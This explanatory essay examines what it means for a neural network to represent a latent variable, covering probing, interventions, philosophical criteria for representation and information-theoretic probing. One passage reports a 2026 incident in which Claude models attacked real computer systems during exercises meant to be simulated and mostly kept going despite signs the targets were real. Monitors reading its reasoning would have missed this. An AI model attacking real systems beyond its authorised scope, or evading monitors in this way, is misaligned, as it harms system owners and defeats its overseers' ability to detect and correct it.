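# When Is a Latent Variable Represented Inside a Neural Network?

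## The question and the background it needs

A latent variable is a quantity that someone posits to explain how data arose, but that the data don't contain. For example, a product reviewer's mood affects the wording of the review, but readers see only the words. Researchers often say that a neural network trained on such data "represents" the latent variable. They might say that a language model represents the writer's mood, or that a network trained on lists of moves from a board game represents the position on the board. Such statements are harder to justify than they look, partly because "represents" is used for claims of quite different strength.

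A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a language model, the examples are pieces of text, and the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The function works in stages called layers. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers as a recursion in which the input is a(0) and layer l computes a(l) from a(l−1). The vector of numbers a(l) is the network's activation at layer l for that input. Anyone who runs the network can read these numbers, but it is much less obvious what they stand for, if anything. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is because developers design the training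 process and not the resulting computation.

Most of the evidence comes from a few techniques. A probe is a small model trained to predict a labelled variable from a network's activations. An intervention changes an activation while the network runs, so that researchers can see how the output changes. Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations to shift the network's behaviour in a chosen way.

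### Where the data come from

The data-generating process is whatever produced the training data, described as variables and the causal links between them. A causal graph represents this process with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its possible effects. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, give the example of an employee who may or may not bring an umbrella to work. The weather influences the forecast, and the weather, the forecast and a late start to the morning all influence the umbrella. The graph has no arrow from the late start to the forecast, which means that the late start does not influence the forecast. If a dataset recorded only forecasts and umbrellas, those two would be its observed variables, and the weather and the late start would be latent.

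Jin and Rinard then apply the idea to text by training a language model on short programs that move a robot around an eight-by-eight grid. Each training example gave the grids before and after the program ran, and the program itself, which was six to ten actions long. The grids in between never appeared. They are latent variables with a clear meaning, since the rules of the programming language fix what each action does.

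Even here, the data may be consistent with more than one process. Jin and Rinard imagine a corpus that consists of a single program, in which the robot puts down a marker and then turns right. The two commands might do what their names suggest, or the first might send the robot to a random location and the second might bring it back, put down the marker and turn it. Both accounts give the same final grid but different grids after the first command. A larger and more varied corpus rules out many such alternatives. Still, a latent variable is always part of some proposed account of the data, so asking whether a network represents "the" hidden state assumes one account.

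### Three claims

In a classic case from 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron whose activation predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, treat the neuron as a possible model of the writer's state of mind. Someone who says that this neuron "represents" something may be making at least three separate claims.

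The explanatory claim is that the variable explains the data. Here, that means writers have moods that affect the reviews they write. This claim is about people and reviews, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a network on the reviews.

The behavioural claim is that the network's outputs are what we would expect if it tracked the variable. For example, if the variable is sentiment, the network should give more probability to further praise after a glowing first sentence. Testing this requires only inputs and outputs.

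The internal claim is that some state inside the network carries the variable and that later stages of the computation use that state to produce the output. The sentiment neuron made the first part seem easy to show, since its activation correlated with sentiment. The second part is less certain. Li and colleagues note that a 2019 paper questioned the neuron's role in prediction, with unclear results.

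The behavioural claim does not entail the internal one. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Sharkey and colleagues cite a less artificial case, a small network that adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might do this by adding digits and carrying, but the network used a Fourier transform, a method that works with waves of different frequencies. Someone who assumed from the correct answers that the network added digits and carried would have been wrong.

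A successful probe does not settle the internal claim either. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher can tell from a layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, which is a correlation. An earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusals, that is evidence of a causal effect, at least on the prompts tested, but it does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal. Philosophers have long debated a further question, whether carrying and using a variable is enough to represent it or whether a representation must also be capable of error.

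### Two machines

For example, suppose two hidden machines write strings of letters. Machine A writes "a" with probability 0.9 and "b" with probability 0.1, and machine B does the reverse. Each machine chooses its letters independently. A fair coin flip decides which machine writes each whole string. The causal graph has one latent node, the machine, with an arrow to every letter.

Suppose the string begins "aa". Machine A produces that opening with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and machine B with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Since the machines were equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, that A is producing the string. The best prediction for the next letter averages over the two machines, so the probability of another "a" is 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

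A predictor can do this without storing the whole string. Each "a" multiplies the odds in favour of A by nine, and each "b" divides them by nine. If d is the number of a's minus the number of b's, the odds are 9 to the power d, and their logarithm is d × ln 9, or about 2.2 × d.

| Letters so far | d | Probability of machine A | Probability that the next letter is "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
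| "b" | −1 | 0.100 | 0.180 |
| "a", "aab", "aba" or "baa" | 1 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| "aa" | 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| "aaa" | 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, works through nearly the same case, but with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so ln 4 replaces ln 9. Chedid calls a summary like d predictively sufficient, meaning that someone who has the summary can't predict the next letter any better by also seeing the full string.

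Real networks can learn to predict like this. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on sequences from two equally likely coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. They trained a second one on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. On test sequences from the two original coins, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. For two ideal Bayesian predictors with the same prior knowledge as the respective networks, the difference was 2.290 bits. This is strong evidence for the behavioural claim, but Feder and Urbanke caution that "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

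Suppose someone examines a network trained on the two machines and finds that one number in its activations equals d, and that the later layers compute the prediction from this number. Does the network represent the machine, the probability of the machine, or a letter count?

The argument for the machine is that it explains why d is useful. Without two machines of opposite bias, d would not help predict the next letter. But the activations depend only on the string, and the string does not determine which machine wrote it. On average, machine B wrote one of every 82 strings that begin "aa", and the network's state for that string is exactly the same as for the other 81. Anyone who holds that the state represents the machine has to say that it represents the wrong one in that case, which may be acceptable, since maps and instruments can also be wrong.

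The probability of the machine does not have this problem, because 0.988 is the correct probability whichever machine was used. An ideal predictor would also calculate it. But the network need not, because its later layers could go straight from d to the prediction, and then nothing in the activations would equal 0.988. One could reply that d is already the log-odds of machine A, measured in units of ln 9. That is arithmetically correct, but it complicates probing, because a linear probe that recovers the log-odds will recover the count difference just as well.

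The letter count is the simplest answer because it refers only to letters that the network received. A network trained on Chedid's version of the example could store the same d. Only the later layers' use of that number would then be specific to machines with biases of 0.9 and 0.1. After "aa", a network trained on those machines should predict another "a" with probability 0.89, and one trained on Chedid's version with probability of about 0.76. This is a good argument for the count if we look only at the state, but a poor one if the state's use helps determine what it represents.

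In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) ask what a perfect predictor's internal summary of a sequence should contain. If the order of the items carries no information, the summary should contain a sufficient statistic, which here is the count. If the sequence comes from one of a few possible sources, it should contain the probability of each source. The two machines fit both descriptions, so this theory of ideal prediction does not decide between the count and the probabilities.

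Richer data can make it possible to distinguish the candidates. Suppose every string began with a mark showing which machine was more likely to generate it, at odds of three to one. After "aa", the probability of A would be about 0.996 if the mark favoured A and 0.964 if it favoured B, while d would be 2 in both cases. A network could combine the mark and d into one number or keep them separate until the output, and a researcher could find out which it did.

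Experiments have exploited gaps of this kind. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences whose hidden state changes from one token to the next. They distinguish learning how the process works from inferring which state it is in now. For one process, several probability distributions over the hidden states lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between those distributions (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the finding to hidden states made up of several parts. It reports that networks encode uncertainty about each part separately, even when the activations have room for the joint distribution.

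*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives a comparison closer to "probability or count". The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The trained network identified the chain behind a sequence when the set was small, but with a large set it could instead predict from running statistics of the sequence, a method that works for any chain. In the networks that identified the chain, an internal vector encoded the probability of each chain rather than the raw statistics of neighbouring states. Copying that vector from the network's run on one sequence into its run on a second made it predict the second using the first sequence's chain. So the question can have an answer for a particular network, and the answer can differ between networks of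 the same design. It stays open for the two machines as first described, where each candidate is a fixed function of d or a cause that d tracks imperfectly.

### What depends on the answer

The choice of words would matter little if the two-machine network only received strings like those it was trained on. But people make representational claims mostly because they want to draw conclusions about other cases. The field's goals, as Sharkey and colleagues list them, include predicting how models will act in unseen situations and monitoring them for signs of dangerous cognition.

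Some evidence suggests that claims about a network's internal variables help predict its behavior. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct after the inputs had changed. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two bounds, and the change could be as small as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their best method first located internal variables that play a causal role when the model answers familiar questions correctly, then checked whether the model still computed them on the new input. A feature that merely correlates with correct answers on familiar inputs is less likely to keep doing so when the inputs change. Across five tasks, the method raised the average AUC-ROC, which measures how well a score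 separates right answers from wrong ones, by 13.84% over earlier methods.

Confusing the claims can cause problems. Joshi and colleagues describe probes that accurately read a concept from a direction in the activations, even though steering along that direction does not reliably change behaviour. The confusion also affects how people explain failures. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulated. Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as a simulation.

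In September the company withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. For the most serious incident, researchers had rerun the model from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real. It mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Some of Anthropic's newer monitors, which read the model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A reliable internal measure of whether the model was treating its surroundings as real would have been valuable. Anthropic analysed the model's activations, but found only weak evidence that the model's statements sometimes conflicted with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

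## Information, use and error: what representing requires

An internal measure of what a model takes its surroundings to be would need a standard for when an activation represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that machine learning researchers often use "representation" to mean any intermediate activation, so every activation counts as one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a slightly stricter usage, in which a state represents whatever it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. Baker and colleagues don't consider this usage a mistake, since it lets researchers study, for example, how much irrelevant detail a layer discards without first settling what a representation is.

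Harding is interested in a stronger sense of representation, in which a state stands for a property and this fact helps explain the system's performance. For example, a model might take "she" to refer to the patient in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell", but take "he" to refer to the doctor when the pronoun is changed. If we explain this by saying that the model represents the doctor as male, we are using "represents" in the stronger sense. Our explanation implies that the model would have behaved differently without that representation.

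*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) relates this sense to the philosopher William Ramsey's "job description challenge", which holds that calling a state a representation should explain something that calling it a reliable causal relay does not. The bimetallic strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms, and the bending operates a switch. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little to this explanation unless the system uses the strip as a stand-in for temperature.

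Problems arise when a conclusion about representation in the strong sense rests only on evidence for the weak sense. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, identify this problem in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that large models come to have similar representations because they all approximate one underlying reality. The geometric evidence is that inputs that produce similar activations in one model tend to do so in others. This shows that the models organise their inputs in similar ways, but not what any of their states is about. Landau and Keren also cite a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, in which many of the reported similarities disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more numerous as models grow.

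A state's content is what the state is about, and its vehicle is the thing that has the content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the letters "barn", which mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. The vehicle is the same, but readers of each language process it differently. Harding takes the vehicle in a neural network to be a pattern of activations. Later layers respond only to the activation values, so an account of representation has to explain how those values come to have a content.

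### Harding's criteria

Harding's main example is an invented case about BERT, a language model from 2018. After extra training to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model represented the noun "waltzes" as a verb. Any real explanation would be more complicated, but nobody could check this one without knowing what it would be for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to get it wrong here.

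The proposal begins by cutting the network at one layer. Everything before the cut turns an input s into an activation h(s), and everything after it turns h(s) into an output. The task D is a set of inputs, together with a measure of how good each possible output is. The activations for all the inputs in the task form a pattern, h(D). Harding suggests that h(D) represents a property Z if three criteria hold:

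- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for an input s in D.

In the waltz example, the researcher would have to show that BERT's activations differ systematically between nouns and verbs, and that the later layers use this difference to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The activation for "waltzes" would also have to be the kind that verbs normally produce. If so, changing only that activation to the kind that nouns produce should lead the model to classify the sentence as grammatical.

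Carrying information about something would not be enough to represent it. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual field, who reaches left for an object on the right. Because the flip is perfectly regular, this person's visual states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's. If representing were only carrying information, those states would contain no error. Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. A horse in poor light might trigger a state that dogs normally trigger. We want to say that the state represents a dog and is mistaken. But the state correlates even better with "a dog, or a horse in poor light", and if that is its content, there was no mistake.

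Harding models the criteria mainly on Shea's account, which distinguishes among correlations by what they explain. The account starts from task functions, Shea's term for outcomes that a system produces robustly, in response to varied inputs, and that natural selection, learning or a similar process has stabilised. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function. A state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system's internal algorithm achieves the outcome.

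Some cells in a frog's retina fire when a little black thing passes. This correlation helps explain how frogs catch food, but only when combined with the fact that little black things tend to be nutritious flying objects. The firing also correlates with nutritious flying objects, and that correlation explains how frogs catch food directly, so the firing represents nutritious flying objects. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake.

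The robustness requirement stops the account from applying to everything. On Shea's view, a plant that closes its flowers whenever the temperature drops does not represent the evening, because a single cue drives the response. If the plant also responds to light, it has two ways of detecting evening, and its internal states could well represent the time of day.

Harding's information criterion corresponds to Shea's correlations, and showing that the network uses the information is a first step towards explaining its success. The misrepresentation criterion reflects Shea's view that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure, as when someone misses a train because they thought it was not yet eight o'clock.

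Harding describes the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions. Philosophers who accept all three fill them in differently. Some emphasise what produces a state, some what uses it, and others its role in reasoning. Harding wants experiments on language models to be useful to all of them. The criteria also leave out parts of Shea's account, such as what it takes to implement an algorithm, and they do not settle which stage of training gives a language model its functions. BERT, for example, learned to fill in missing words before it learned to judge grammar. Because the criteria are so flexible, someone with a stricter theory could deny that a state represents anything even if it meets all three.

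### Yetman's alternative

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for representation and stays neutral about whether they are necessary. A system's internal state R represents a feature z if R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. "Information" means mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z), where H is entropy, the average surprise at a variable's value. Mutual information is above zero whenever R and z are not independent. This first condition is weak, so the account relies mainly on the other three. A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. But a driver's behaviour depends only on the information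 about the streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink.

Yetman's account drops two parts of Harding's, one of which is the reference to a particular task. Yetman argues that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. For example, having a map of Toronto explains how someone can get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also between any other two points in the city. Saying only that they have a map for the first trip would explain much less.

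This describes well what we want from a representational claim, but the criteria probably still depend on a task. Yetman concedes that whether behaviour is robust depends partly on the task and the environment, so the third condition makes the criteria task-relative again. Landau and Keren question whether it is even coherent to assess content independently of any task. A defender of Harding can treat generality as something to discover. If a model uses the same activations for part of speech when it judges grammar, answers questions and completes sentences, researchers can make the general claim. If it uses them only to judge grammar, the claim should be limited to that task.

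Yetman also drops misrepresentation as a requirement, arguing that accuracy alone does not explain a system's success. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will consistently get lost, while one who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only those right.

That is true, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, not that every failure come from an error or that every error cause a failure. The highway map seems to support the criterion, because a map can be wrong about the side streets only if it represents them, and the error will matter once the driver leaves the highway. The map held the wrong way round shows that content explains behaviour only together with the way the system processes it, which Shea's account already includes. Yetman adds that knowledge is representational although it cannot be false. One could answer that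 the state that amounts to knowledge might have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

There is also a practical reason to keep the criterion. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using a language model's activations. The probes did well on the original statements but much worse on negated versions, in some cases below chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that usually accompanies truth. Yetman replies that the activations still carried information about truth, if only indirectly. But anyone who wanted to monitor a model with such a probe would need to know whether the activation was wrong about the truth of a negated statement or right about something else, and they couldn't determine that from a measure of information.

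### A definition by factorisation

Li and colleagues define mathematically what it means for a network's internal space to contain a "world model". For them, a world model need only capture the current state of the world, not the effects of actions. They illustrate the several parts of their definition with the sentiment neuron.

| Symbol | What it is | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Reviewers, their emotions and the reviews they write |
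| α | Observation function, from W to X | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | Input | The text of a review |
| f₁ | First part of the network, from X to Z | The calculations up to the chosen layer |
| Z | Internal space | The activations of the neurons |
| M | The model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ | Map from W to M | A person's labelling of the sentiment |
| g | Map from Z to M | Reading off the value of one neuron |

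Z contains the world model M if φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world. This means that mapping the world directly to M with φ must give the same result as going through the network, where α turns the world into a text, f₁ turns the text into activations, and g computes M from the activations.

Without limits on φ and g, the definition rules nothing out. If only g has to be simple, g can read the value of any chosen neuron, and φ can be defined as the result of writing a review, running the network on it and reading that neuron's value. The equation then holds by definition, even if the network's parameters are random, and M need not be anything a person could describe.

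Now suppose that only φ has to be simple, and let it be the review's sentiment. If the activations contain enough information to reconstruct the text, g could be a separate classifier that reconstructs the review and determines its sentiment. The equation would hold again, but g would be computing the sentiment itself. We would learn only that the review contains evidence of its sentiment and that the network has preserved that evidence.

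Li and colleagues therefore require both maps to come from classes of simple functions the researcher specifies in advance. For g, the class might contain only linear functions, or only the values of single neurons. Choosing a class for φ is harder, because nobody has a mathematical description of reviewers and their emotions. Li and colleagues suggest functions that a person can understand, or in practice ones that a human labeller can compute quickly, and admit that this is somewhat vague.

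The sentiment neuron meets both restrictions, but labellers judge sentiment from the text of the review alone. If a bored employee writes a glowing review for money, the labeller and the neuron will probably both classify it as positive, and both will be wrong about the writer. So the evidence shows that the neuron tracks how positive the text sounds, but it is evidence about the writer's mood only to the extent that mood and text go together.

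In practice the equation only has to hold approximately, which allows for misrepresentation. Since φ gives the right answer independently of the network, a review that φ labels positive and g labels negative can count as an error. Li and colleagues do not say how many errors are acceptable. They mention a study that claimed to find a world model using maps that did much better than chance but were far from perfect, and they consider this reasonable evidence that the network was doing more than memorising superficial statistics.

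They add conditions to rule out uninteresting cases, such as when an equally simple map could read M directly from the input. They also define a causal world model, whose value determines some aspect of the output. Fixing the sentiment neuron's value at zero made the network write negative text, and fixing it at one made the text positive. This world model is incomplete, since sentiment alone generally doesn't determine the next character.

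### Hard cases

A lookup table that plays a game perfectly is surprisingly difficult to exclude. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 reachable positions but 549,946 possible sequences of moves, including unfinished games, because players can reach the same position by making moves in different orders. A program could store one row for each sequence, containing the best next move if the game isn't over. Its internal state would be a vector with one entry per row, where the entry for the current sequence is one and all the others are zero.

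This state carries complete information about the board, and the program uses it to choose good moves. If a fault selected the wrong row, the state would correspond to the wrong board. A linear map can recover the board from the state, since it can assign a separate board to each entry. On a literal reading, the program therefore meets Harding's criteria, Yetman's conditions and Li and colleagues' basic definition.

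None of them would welcome this result. Yetman argues that lookup tables are not representational and that they characteristically fail to generalise, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 gives no answer for 13 × 13. But if a table covers an entire finite game, there are no new cases for it to fail on. Li and colleagues warn that linear maps become powerful when the spaces have many dimensions. Their warning applies here, because the map would need 549,946 columns and would itself contain the knowledge of how moves produce positions.

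Shea's account does better, because it requires an algorithm that operates on real vehicles. On average, about a hundred rows correspond to each position, but the program has no internal state that those rows share. If someone changes the move in one row, the program will blunder after that sequence and still play perfectly after every other sequence that leads to the same position. A program that first worked out the position and then looked up a move would look the same in normal play, but changing its move for that position would make it blunder after all of those sequences. Shea argues that real vehicles explain why errors spread in patterns like this.

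A second difficulty is information that a network carries but does not use. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal space has two parts, Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ contains a world model, but the later layers use only Z₂. Baker and colleagues note that many researchers would call the state in Z₁ a representation because it carries information, possibly in a format that later layers could use. The state fails Harding's use criterion and Yetman's condition on mechanistic role. However, Yetman's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so failing one does not strictly rule out that the state is a representation.

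Such states are probably common. Mallory observes in *Representation in LLMs* that a medium can vary in ways that don't affect the operations performed on it. Baker and colleagues cite image networks that were trained only to categorise objects, but whose middle layers also made an object's pose linearly decodable. The later layers had no obvious need for pose in this task, though they may still have used it.

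A probe may sometimes recover a variable that the network itself never computed. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a network that receives moves from the board game Othello and keeps only a record of them. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules, replay the moves and report the position, even if the network never worked it out. A state that the network does not use can still help a researcher who wants to know the variable's value. But it does not explain the network's output, so it is not a representation in Harding's sense.

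If Harding's third criterion required some input in the task to produce an error, a state that later layers read and that is always right would not qualify. That seems wrong, because a network should not lose a representation by becoming perfectly accurate. The words "at least in principle" allow a more generous reading, on which an error induced by a researcher would count. The researcher could replace the activation with one from a different input, and it would then be wrong about the input the network received. But nearly every state that passes the use criterion could misrepresent in this way, so the third criterion would exclude very little.

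It still forces researchers to specify what would count as an error, which depends on the content they propose. The state of the two-machine network might always be right about the letter count but sometimes wrong about the machine. Perfect accuracy is not a good reason to prefer the count, since the disjunction problem shows that one can always find a content that makes a state correct. Shea's account seems to favour the machine, because the count helps explain good predictions through its correlation with the machine.

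## What a probe measures

Harding and Yetman both begin with the requirement that an activation carry information about the variable. Researchers usually test this with a probe. Suppose the variable is whether a review is positive. A researcher runs a trained network on several thousand labelled reviews and records each review's activation at one layer, without changing the network. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the activation, using most of the reviews, and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes a score for each label, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights until the correct labels get high probabilities. Only the result on the test reviews counts, because the probe may have memorised the training ones.

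### From loss to bits

If the probe gives probability q to the correct label, its loss on that example is −log₂ q bits. The loss is zero when q is 1, one bit when q is 0.5, and about 3.3 bits when q is 0.1. The average loss over the population of examples is the probe's expected cross-entropy, and the average over the test set estimates it.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show what this number implies. Call the variable Y and the activation A. Mutual information is symmetric, so the formula in Yetman's account can also be written I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(Y | A) directly, because that would take the true probability of every label given every activation. But the expected cross-entropy of any probe equals H(Y | A)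 plus an error term, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. This term is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, and it is never negative. It follows that

I(Y; A) ≥ H(Y) − expected cross-entropy of the probe.

If the two values of a yes/no variable are equally common, its entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activation carries at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about the variable. The activation can't carry more than 1 bit, but the loss alone doesn't determine where the true figure lies between 0.8 and 1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) credits Zhu and Rudzicz with splitting a probe's loss into label entropy, mutual information and probe error. Here the split is 0.2 = 1 − I(Y; A) + error. The activation might carry 0.8 bits and the probe have no error, or the activation might carry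 the full 1 bit and the probe have an error of 0.2 bits.

Accuracy alone is not enough to calculate the bound. Suppose two probes are each right 95% of the time on the same balanced variable. One always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, so its loss is 0.29 bits and the bound is 0.71 bits. The other always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, and the large penalty for each confident mistake raises its loss to 0.66 bits and lowers the bound to 0.34 bits.

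### Why information alone says little about the network

Pimentel and colleagues then use the same theory to question whether probing makes sense at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. The amount that an activation encodes about a variable is the mutual information between the two.
2. The network computes the activation from the input X and nothing else. Processing cannot add information about a variable, a result known as the data-processing inequality, so I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X).
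3. Different inputs produce different activations, so in principle one could work back from the activations to the input. Working back is also processing, so I(Y; X) ≤ I(Y; A).
4. The two quantities are therefore equal. A perfect probe would reveal how much a text tells us about the variable, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

The two machines from the first section illustrate this conclusion. After two letters, the string is "aa" or "bb" 82% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty about the machine. Otherwise it is "ab" or "ba", which leaves one full bit. The average is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1, or 0.258 bits, so the string carries 0.742 bits about the machine. A network that counts letters and a network that assigns an arbitrary vector to each of the four strings both carry the same 0.742 bits, so a probe that estimates mutual information cannot distinguish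 them.

The claim that different inputs give different activations needs support, because many individual operations inside a transformer discard information. Pimentel and colleagues defended it by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so an exact coincidence is extremely unlikely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) now proves the claim for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models but not of BERT. With randomly chosen starting parameters and ordinary gradient training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final-token activation is zero. Exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens exactly the same initial vector. The paper also reports no collisions in about five billion comparisons between prompts, and an algorithm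 that reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from one layer of GPT-2 Small without an error.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, a probe's low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. If the prompt determines the variable and the proof covers the activation, the information cannot be absent. But calling it "present" then says very little, because a tiny difference between activations contributes as much to mutual information as a large one, whether or not anything later in the network responds to it. In the first layer of one Llama model, the closest two prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues tested had activations only 0.001 apart.

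### The case for the strongest probe

To estimate mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a lower expected loss gives a tighter bound. Other researchers had worried that a powerful probe might learn the task instead of revealing what the activations encode. Pimentel and colleagues call this distinction a false dichotomy. A probe can only learn to predict the variable from activations that carry information about it, and the more it learns, the more of that information it reveals. On this view, a simple probe that fails gives a loose estimate of the mutual information.

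They applied this advice to BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. English part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the best probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations carried at least 3.38 bits of information about the labels. For comparison, they probed fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. The loss was 0.39 bits, so nearly all the information was available from the word alone.

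In six of the languages, the BERT probe did slightly worse than the fastText probe. Yet Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT's activation identifies the word, which determines its fastText vector, so the activation must contain at least as much of the information as the vector. They attribute the result to the difficulty of learning the relevant functions from limited data. That explanation is reasonable, but it means that their results depended on how easy the information was to extract, even though they deliberately searched for the strongest probe. They acknowledge this problem and end by recommending that researchers study ease of extraction instead of probe size or information.

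### Usable information

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the data-processing argument but reject its first step, the assumption that probing should estimate mutual information. They don't think the argument makes probing pointless. An encrypted document carries exactly as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but only the decrypted version is much use to a reader without the key. Decryption is useful even though it adds no information, and they think a network is useful in the same way when it makes a property of its input easier to predict.

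The measure they use instead comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts with a class of probes V, for example all linear probes. Let H_V(Y | A) be the lowest expected loss that any probe in V can reach when it sees the activation, and H_V(Y) the lowest that any can reach without seeing it. The usable information is the difference:

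I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A).

The class V must include probes that ignore the activation, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information, so the strongest-probe position is the special case with no limit on the probe's computation. With any narrower class, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information.

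For example, let a and b each be +1 or −1 at random, and let Y be whether they are equal. Together a and b determine Y, so their mutual information with Y is 1 bit. But the best linear probe for Y ignores both a and b, so the linearly usable information is zero. It rises to 1 bit if the next layer computes the product ab, which is +1 when a and b are equal and −1 when they differ. Lee and Kondor (2026) tested this in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* with a and b mixed into vectors of 64 numbers. Linear probes scored 50.1%, which is chance, while quadratic probes, which can multiply pairs of numbers, scored 100%.

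The argument for accessibility is stronger when the calculation is harder. Suppose a network receives a large number n, the product of two primes p and q, where p is the smaller. Since n fixes p, it also fixes whether p leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3 (leaving aside p = 3). A network that only copied n into its activations would carry complete information about that remainder. But no publicly known method can find the remainder efficiently on an ordinary computer when n is large, and a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. If a linear probe reliably read the remainder for numbers new to both the network and the probe, the network must have done the hard part of the calculation, most likely by factorising n. The network might still have no use for the remainder, since the probe might be picking up a by-product of p itself. A probe that could factorise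 n would succeed even if the network had only copied n, so its success would show only that the network had kept its input.

A successful probe is stronger evidence that the network has done something difficult when the variable is harder to get from the input. Adding up positive and negative words is enough to judge the sentiment of many reviews fairly well, so a successful linear probe for sentiment is much weaker evidence than one for a variable that is hard to compute.

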